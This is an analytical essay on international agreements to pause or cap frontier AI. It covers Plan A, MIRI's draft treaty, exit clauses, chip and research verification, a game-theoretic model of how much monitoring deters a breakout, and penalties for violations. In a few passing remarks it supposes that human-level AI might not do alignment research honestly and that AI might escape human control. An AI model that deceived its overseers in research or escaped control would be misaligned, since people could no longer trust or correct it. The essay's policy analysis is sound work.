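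Training stops at first, while the two countries locate their chips and put them under joint monitoring. It speeds up again in the early 2030s, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train and sell models, but in data centres that the other country can audit.

Developers also have to publish how they train their models, including designs and alignment techniques. Conversations with customers remain private. Kokotajlo argues that this openness would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let other companies and countries catch up. Regulators try to ensure that most progress comes from larger training runs, which are easier to monitor than new algorithms.

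In Plan A's scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s at systems that can do what the best human experts do, but faster and more cheaply. The plan therefore permits AGI and forbids only superintelligence. Developers keep these systems in guarded data centres and have enormous numbers of them work on alignment. They go on to build superintelligence in 2040, once they are very confident that alignment has been solved, but the pause can continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

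Alexander gives several reasons for not simply halting for good:

- Agreements break down. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran survived for only about two years.
- Some chips would stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of them, and that a secret project using these would need more than a decade to reach a runaway improvement in AI.
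- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous system, and no agreement could then be verified.

He concludes that the parties should use the limited time to solve alignment with the help of AI. He adds his own argument that a very long delay would also lead to deaths, because advanced AI could protect people from pandemics and nuclear war.

These are good arguments against a halt with no plan for ending it. They are weaker against the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets conditions for ending the halt, and Plan A could break down in the same way. If the agreement collapsed in 2036, both countries would have systems at the level of top experts and far more chips than when they signed. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore requires the parties to destroy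 data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or build its new data centres where the rival could easily reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks the pause would come too late. He expects that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and then press ahead, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Scher and colleagues argue that early AGI systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, that stronger ones are more dangerous to build, and that no one can be confident such systems would do the research honestly. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

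The choice depends largely on how long an agreement would last and how far people can trust research done by human-level AI. A halt seems safer if the agreement would hold for thirty years, because researchers could work on alignment without dangerous systems around. After a halt of only eight years, alignment might be little closer to being solved. Plan A reduces the temptation to cheat, since each government gets most of the benefits of AI by complying. But it leaves less time to respond to a violation, because a violator would start from a much more advanced system.

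Plan A is also vague about what counts as a violation. In one episode, American regulators are alarmed by a training practice that their Chinese counterparts consider safe. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that an agreement like this is only a transparency mechanism. The objection is at least partly right. Hiding chips would be a clear breach, but a new training practice would break no rule until the governments agreed to forbid it, and the company using it might have finished by then. Plan A would need an interim rule, such as a ban on any disputed practice until the parties settle the matter.

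Publishing research creates another problem. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and make spreading the results a serious crime. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, but thought secrecy would at least delay the discovery.

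### How the agreement should end

States will hesitate to sign an agreement that might bind them forever, or to rely on one that their rivals can leave at any time. In July 2026 Finke surveyed ways an agreement on frontier AI could relax its limits. None of the eight comparable agreements he examined, which include START and the Paris Agreement, specifies what has to be achieved before it ends. Most run for a fixed term or let members withdraw.

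Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has really fallen. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. Governments will also want to keep some control over the decision, and may have more confidence in a condition that has worked in earlier treaties. His ratings are:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accurate | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
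|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
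| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Each condition can be exploited. If the limits are set to expire on a known date, developers can prepare to start racing the next day. Someone who wants to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. If the limits last until certain countries join a global project, any of those countries can prolong them by staying out.

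Readiness is the most accurate condition, but nobody knows how to measure it. Scher and colleagues suggest that limits might end when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Other conditions include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. These aims are sensible, but two governments could disagree for decades about whether they had achieved them.

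Finke would therefore impose the limits immediately and decide later how to lift them. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer before settling on any binding cuts. For AI, he recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and they need the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.

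An extension needs the parties' consent, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait for the limits to lapse. A known end date also weakens the threat to resume racing, which helps sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the final year, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so each has a reason to cheat. Expecting this, each also has a reason to cheat the year before, and so on back to the start. The prospect of an extension reduces this problem but does not remove it. It would be safer to hold the review after five years and keep the limits in force until the parties agreed to relax them. Finke suggests that the consent of certain members could be enough, which would stop a single minor state from blocking a change.

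A fixed cap on computing power would also lose much of its effect over five years if research continued freely. At the threefold annual rate, methods would become 243 times as efficient, so a run at 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP could at the start. Finke recognises that a cap alone does not pause development. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly or restrict research just to keep capabilities from rising.

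Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He has in mind a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members could start building in time to stay ahead. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

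The same clause would help a member that wanted to break away, since four months is more than half of the seven-month lead that Finke assumes American models have over Chinese ones. Longer notice would give the others more time to respond to a departure, but it would also slow their own response if an outsider caught up. The parties could resolve this by allowing a quick, joint increase in the cap when an outsider approached it, and requiring long notice from any state that left alone.

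The draft from MIRI is far stricter. Under *Article XV*, a departing state must place its covered chips under approved control or make them permanently unusable. Even then, other states may act against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. This closes the loophole in exit clauses like the one North Korea used. But a government unsure about the danger would probably refuse to sign such terms, and one determined to leave might refuse to hand over its chips.

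### Objections to limiting AI at all

Some people reject all such limits because they would delay the benefits of AI. Alexander accepts that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and that it has led to preventable poverty and deaths. But he describes the choice here as one between curing cancer in 2035 and letting tiny machines consume the solar system in 2033. He adds that even with the slowdown in Plan A, progress would be faster than most critics expect. In the scenario, the economy can double each year, and AI does so much of the work by 2036 that only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. A dividend from the new wealth supports everyone else.

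This reply depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. If AI progresses slowly, an agreement would impose burdens to prevent something that was not about to happen. Mowshowitz concedes that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. Supporters of a halt cannot offer the same growth. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would, over about 20 years, transform society as much as the internet did. But patients would have to wait for cures that only a more capable general system could provide. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable.

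Governments might also misuse the powers they need to enforce the limits. A state has to watch its own companies and citizens to know where every large group of chips is and what researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the current course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with little public oversight. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, openness about their use, and control by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse.

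The comparison with a private superintelligence is persuasive if such a system is likely. Someone who doubts that would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative tyranny. The safeguards would also work better in some countries than in others. An American researcher could challenge an intrusive inspection in court, while a Chinese researcher would have much less protection from the state. Limits on chips are easier to defend against these objections than limits on research, because inspectors can examine a data centre without questioning people about their ideas.

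Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under MIRI's draft, the owner of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not legally train a competitor. Plan A addresses this more directly by requiring the leading companies to publish the methods that put them ahead, while its ceiling gives others time to reach the same level. Kokotajlo expects many similar products to compete, with their makers disclosing what went into them, much as food companies list ingredients. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who does not agree with the whole proposal, praised its emphasis on transparency and on spreading the technology. A halt could similarly require the owners of models above the limit to license them to competitors on equal terms.

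## Detecting a violation in time to respond

An agreement can deter a breakout only if others are likely to discover one in time to respond. Their chance of doing so depends on what inspectors can see, how much access governments will give them, and how long a secret project needs to succeed.

### What the parties can check in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, making sure declared chips do only permitted work, and finding existing chips nobody has declared. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips is the weakest part, and that it will get harder as dangerous training needs less computing power. An agreement that restricts research needs checks on people as well as on chips.

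| What the parties check | Main methods | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Factory inspections, a register of all new chips | Inspections could start soon, a register needs some engineering |
| Chip location | Video inspections, timed signals to the chip | Video is fairly well established, timed signals are close to ready |
| Declared data centres | Visits, power meters | Ready |
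| What chips are doing | Counters inside chips, outside sensors, repeat runs of declared work | Mostly at the laboratory stage |
| Research staff | Interviews, resident auditors, automated review of code | Interviews could start now, automated review needs development |
| What insiders know | Protected and paid whistleblowing | Ready, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Undeclared sites | Satellites, informants, intercepted communications | In use, with uncertain success |

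Chip production is comparatively easy to monitor because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production.

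Chips already sold are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so inspectors with official declarations and a right of access should locate a much larger share.

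A server at a known location can check where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection as a relatively established method, and audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply as a novel one. Governments could test these methods while enforcing export controls, before an AI agreement depended on them.

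Ansari rates 20 methods on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Visits to data centres are deployable now, and power meters can already show roughly how much computing a site does. To enforce a cap on training compute, inspectors would also need to know what the chips are computing, which is much harder to find out. Counters built into chips could measure this, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Even the faster schedule would finish well after 2028, when Kokotajlo expects AI to have automated AI research.

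Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner, because inspectors could attach some of them to existing hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one model of Nvidia chip to investigate whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors could use the record as evidence in later checks, but it would contain no information about undeclared chips. Until such methods are ready, the parties could switch off any chips whose use they could not verify, which would be reliable but would also stop useful work.

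### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

Methods that rely on people need less new technology. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who led the work on the MIRI draft treaty, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. He considers whistleblowing and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. For known laboratories, he prefers automated checks, such as software that reads a company's code and alerts inspectors only when it finds signs of banned research. The software would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all of its code.

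*Article IX* of the draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers who once worked on restricted topics, and for monitoring their employment and location. It would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Some of this has precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. The convention also lets members demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so. An AI agreement would therefore do better to make intrusive inspections routine than to wait for one government to accuse another.

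Inspectors could also review the methods used in every large training run on declared chips. A laboratory might discover a new method unnoticed, but inspectors could recognise it as unfamiliar when someone tried to use it at scale. These reviews would cover the largest data centres, but they could not rule out a secret project that used only undeclared chips.

Whistleblowers can report what outsiders cannot see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But nobody may come forward in time. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme 14 years after the treaty banning it came into force.

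Intelligence agencies can monitor another state without its consent, but they are often reluctant to show their evidence, so a third country may not believe an accusation. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Today a secret project needs both chips and expert staff. If AI systems become able to do the research, such a project might need only chips, and fewer people would know enough to report it.

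Combining methods can make up for the weakness of each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The chance would be lower if a violator could weaken all three methods with the same precautions.

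Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could get around the technical layers until research on them has made substantial progress. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mainly on factory monitoring, visits to declared sites, insiders and spies.

### Why inspections can endanger the inspected state

Governments could make many of these checks more effective by giving inspectors greater access, but they have good reason to refuse, because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk helps explain why rivals so seldom agree to limit weapons, even though both would save money. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is only part of the explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could otherwise open its territory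 to inspectors.

Monitoring under an agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors have to catch 60 percent of violations to deter cheating, but any access that lets them catch more than 40 percent also gives their government a tempting opportunity to attack. No level of access would then be acceptable to both sides, even though both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

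Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond compliance, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side sees cheating at once, so a state that cheats only starts the open arms race that would have happened without an agreement, and the other side is no worse off for having signed. A very large advantage from building AGI would therefore not rule out an agreement by itself. But the proof assumes that signing does not weaken a state's ability to respond, and a country that had closed its laboratories might need months to reopen them.

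Two historical cases support the theory. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced other governments that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany weak, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing weaknesses in its own forces.

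During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to the first limits on strategic missiles once they thought they could monitor compliance this way, and accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles only when they judged the exposure to be mild. Coe and Vaynman also credit the success of limits on battleships in the 1920s to spies' ability to verify them. However, the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaties, which makes this example less reassuring.

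Transparency and security conflict most when the activity a treaty limits resembles civilian work and takes place near other secrets. Both are true of AI. A data centre may train a commercial model in one hall and run military software in another, and an inspector who could copy a model's weights would obtain the technology that rivals are competing to build. By this reasoning, inspections would threaten China more than the United States, because the Chinese government keeps more of its affairs secret. But American companies have more to lose from the theft of frontier research as long as they are ahead.

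Methods that show compliance without revealing anything else would ease the conflict, which is the strongest reason to develop the technical layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Domestic politics also matters. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible.

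### Whether imperfect verification is enough

Katzke and Futerman accept this explanation for the rarity of arms control but think an agreement against superintelligence could be an exception. They draw on research by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, which found that technologies are easiest to control when others can tell military from civilian uses, and when neither the armed forces nor the economy depends on them. AI in general meets neither condition. Superintelligence comes closer, they argue, because the project would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist. States can spot such sites by satellite, without inspections. They could also protect their secrets by keeping the largest training clusters away from computers that run military AI.

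They add that verification does not have to be perfect, because in a stag hunt where racing is so dangerous, even slight confidence that the rival will hold back is reason enough to do the same. They also expect a state that recognises the danger to accept some exposure of its secrets to avoid a race.

This reply is convincing for governments that already regard the race as a disaster, since inspections would only have to reassure them. It is less useful against a government that thinks it could win safely, which is the kind that most needs deterring. The claim that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI has also become harder to defend, because companies now build the most capable systems for sale, in the same kind of data centres that serve their customers. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would become harder if more efficient methods, or training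 spread across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

Wagman reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a stag hunt. She considers perfect verification impossible and would aim to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice. The level of detection needed depends on how much a successful cheater would gain and how quickly the other parties could respond.

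### How much monitoring deters a breakout

In November 2026, the economist Gan modeled a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each can keep the pause or secretly continue to develop AI. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to full control over the future. If both countries pause or both continue, they share control equally. If only one continues and nobody stops it, that country gets full control.

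| What a country does | Chance of catastrophe | Value without a catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses together with its rival | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Advances while its rival pauses | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Races against its rival | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Pauses while its rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

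This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can resume development. It would do so because racing gives it 1.0 and continuing to wait gives it only 0.6. The country that cheated then gets 1.0, instead of the 3.2 it would have gotten if the other had kept waiting.

In the model, discoveries happen at random, at an average rate of *m* per month while a country is cheating. If the response window is *w* months long, the chance that nobody discovers the breakout in time is *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is about 2.718. Cheating doesn't pay when

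*3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5*

which simplifies to *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. So a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough. As in the simple deterrence condition, a cheat who is caught loses its lead. It gives up 2.2 compared with an undetected breakout, while an undetected breakout gains it only 0.7 over compliance, and 0.7 is about 32 percent of 2.2.

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

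*m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w*

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, so *w* is 12 and *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a continuing violation.

The cost of monitoring also has to be low enough for both countries to sign. Gan assumes that it costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the monitoring rate. Before this cost, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The rate needed for deterrence must be below this maximum. It is at the start, when the minimum rate costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.

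At a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, a government that weighs average outcomes stops gaining by cheating. If it cheated anyway, perhaps because it overestimated its ability to hide, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold that chance to 10 percent, the parties would need about 0.19 discoveries per month, which would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to them. Even the most monitoring they would pay for at the start gives them only a 49 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. People who think a single breakout would be fatal, as Scher and colleagues do, should not be satisfied with monitoring that only makes cheating unprofitable.

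### Why the response window shrinks

A follower makes progress by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns fastest when the gap is wide, because there is more to copy. In Gan's example, learning accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower closes most of the gap quickly but then has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

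During a pause, both countries keep installing chips, but neither uses them to develop more capable AI. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. If the follower breaks the agreement a year into the pause, it starts from the same capability as before the pause but does its own research twice as fast.

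A simplified version of his model shows how much this matters. Suppose own research closes a distance *a* of the gap each month, and learning closes a share *r* of whatever gap remains. A follower that starts *G* behind then catches up in

*ln(1 + rG / a) / r*

months. Take *r* as 0.132, and let learning be 3.9 times as fast as own research at first, so that *rG / a* is 3.9. The follower needs 12 months. If its own research doubles in speed, it needs about eight, and if the speed doubles again, about five. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives similar times:

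| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window has to be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. If it is shorter, monitoring good enough to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth. The window shrinks to this length at month 18.9, so the agreement can last only until then. By month 24 the parties could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

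The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout. A government that watched only its lead would see no change while the time it had to respond fell by half. A fixed deadline for inspectors would have the same problem. If a treaty required them to discover any breakout within ten months, they would be fast enough at the start, but by month 12 the follower would overtake the leader before they reported it.

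Inspectors therefore have to detect violations faster as the pause goes on, and the parties have to decide quickly how to respond to a finding. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency took 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance, longer than the window in Gan's example even on the first day of the pause.

The window in the model shrinks because computing power grows, so it would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze the number of chips. Chip production is one of the easier things to monitor, so a freeze may be the most practical way to make a pause last. However, the parties would have to give up the other uses of the additional chips, and better research methods could still shorten the window unless the parties restricted research as well.

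### What makes an agreement last longer

Small changes to the example move the end of the agreement by many months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never works |
| The response takes one month to organise | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
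| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would work for almost all of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. After month 31.8, the planned restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. Whether an agreement is possible could therefore depend on spending on better verification beforehand.

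A month spent organising a response shortens the time the agreement can last by about four months. Governments can save time by agreeing in advance on who may order development to resume and by keeping the necessary staff and chips ready. But a country prepared to restart quickly is also better prepared to break out of the agreement.

The agreement is worth more if the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, because the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint falls. Gan simulated this for a 36-month pause and found a reduction of about a third. That would lower the 10 percent risk in the payoff table to 6.8 percent and raise the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating would then be less tempting, and both countries would be willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement could tolerate a window as short as 5.4 months instead of 6.9, so it would last until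 month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer than it would without matched research if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

If the leader would win more than half the control in an open race, the follower gains less from the agreement and more from cheating. The agreement would work only until month 2.9 if the leader expected to win 60 percent, but until month 25.7 if it expected 45 percent.

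An agreement is even harder to sustain when the rivals are nearly equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example. At the original cost, the two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start, but they could at half that cost, because a window of 3.4 months would then be enough.

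If the countries are equal in capability as well, whichever cheats is ahead immediately, and the response window depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead is equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, the rival would have 12 months to respond at the start, and the agreement could last until month 12.4. If nine months of progress were enough, the agreement could last only until month 5.7. If six months were enough, it would never work. Letting the follower catch up before a pause, as Plan A would by making developers publish their methods, may make an agreement seem fairer, but it removes the time that a lead would give the country ahead to respond.

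### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoff table's numbers for the value countries place on survival and control, the costs, and the chances of catastrophe. No evidence determines these numbers, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would survive. The shrinking window is more robust, because it follows from growing computing power whatever the payoffs are. But it depends on the follower being able to use its new chips in secret, which good inspections of declared data centres would make harder.

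Some of his assumptions favor the agreement. He assumes that every discovery is true and public, so monitors never accuse an innocent country. He counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the military exposure, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. He also assumes that the leader's breakout takes 12 months to succeed, however much computing power has grown. If that time shrinks too, the agreement ends at month 12.4. Even when all the conditions are met, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two countries that could keep the agreement may not trust each other enough to do it.

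Gan also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen capability, which may make cheating look more attractive than it is. In his example, a follower that cheated from the first day for the full 36 months without a response would still lose the race afterwards. The leader would restart with better resources and be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. A temporary lead therefore benefits the follower only if it can use that lead, for instance to attack or make demands, before the leader recovers. If it can't, the parties need less monitoring than Gan calculates.

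The most troubling results come from replacing the risks in the payoff table with those of the scenario behind the model. In that scenario, which uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race from the start and 2.3 percent if both keep a 36-month pause. These risks weaken the agreement because a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win than resume development. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

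Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to resume becomes believable. By month 10.4 the window has shrunk too far, so the agreement works for only a little over four months. Assuming a much lower risk from racing, 28 percent, does not help either. The threat is then believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from the agreement that it fails almost immediately at the original cost of monitoring, and after 5.3 months at half the cost. Governments that fear a race this much, or this little, would need a penalty for cheating other than resuming the race themselves.

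## Penalties short of force

If resuming the race is too dangerous to threaten, or too mild to deter, the parties need other penalties. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals. The most detailed since then is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as steps that should normally come before any use of force. The draft does not specify how severe these should be or require anyone to impose them.

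### The penalties, from mild to severe

| Penalty | Who imposes it | How soon it hurts | Cost to the punisher | Effect on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of shared benefits | The other parties | At once | Low | Weak, because they supply most of the benefits |
| Resumed development by the others | Mainly the rival | Within months | A more dangerous race | Strong if the rival can still catch up |
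| Cut-off of chips and chipmaking equipment | The few states that make them | Slowly, because existing chips keep working | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Potentially strong on both, but hard to organise against the United States |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Any large economy | Days for finance, months or years for trade | High | Painful, but small beside a decisive advantage |
| Fines, lost licences and prison | The violator's own government | Days to years | Damage to its own industry | Strong on companies, none on a government that cheats |

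A small country that relies on foreign AI models could lose access to them within hours. The United States and China have less to lose this way, but each could withhold approval for the other's training runs. Under the MIRI draft, any run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either government could stop giving approval as soon as it became suspicious, with almost no harm to itself. That would put pressure on a country that was mostly complying, but not on one in the middle of a breakout, because it would not be seeking approval.

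Resuming development is the only serious penalty that the two rivals can impose on each other without help, but it can be very slow. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It did not suspend its own obligations until February 2019, and it left the treaty that August. Russia kept the missile, and its only penalty was that the treaty no longer restrained the United States.

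Cutting off chips targets AGI more directly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times, partly because they are expensive for American companies. When it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. Three months later the government said it would allow the sales again. A restriction already in force also cannot serve as a threat. To use chips as a penalty, Washington would have to sell some to China under the agreement and stop if China cheated.

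American companies depend on a few chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Together, these suppliers could badly disrupt American AI development. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for military protection, so they seem very unlikely to join an embargo against it.

Even a complete cut-off from new chips leaves the violator with the chips it has. If computing power would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, then after six months the violator would have half the computing power it had planned on, and after a year a quarter. This could ruin a project that needed two more years but would have little effect on one that needed three more months.

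Financial sanctions can take effect faster. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the war continued. The United States is much less exposed to such measures because so much of the world's finance uses dollars.

Trade sanctions between the United States and China would hurt both countries. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent. China also restricted exports of rare earths, whose supply it dominates, and some foreign carmakers soon had to halt production. The two governments agreed to cut the tariffs after about a month. Each showed that it could hurt the other badly but did not want to bear the economic losses for long.

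Domestic penalties can deter people who would gain little from their country's victory. A researcher facing prison may refuse to take part in forbidden research even if the state would gain enormously from it. The MIRI draft requires each party to punish such research severely enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and imprisonment, as a precedent. They also suggest that states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development.

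Fines are less promising. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models. A company close to AGI might regard such a fine as a business expense. No domestic penalty works when the government orders the violation, because it can protect the people involved.

### Who decides that a violation occurred

Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party and the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based the procedure, allows ten days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the council to rule. The council can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend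 the use of force.

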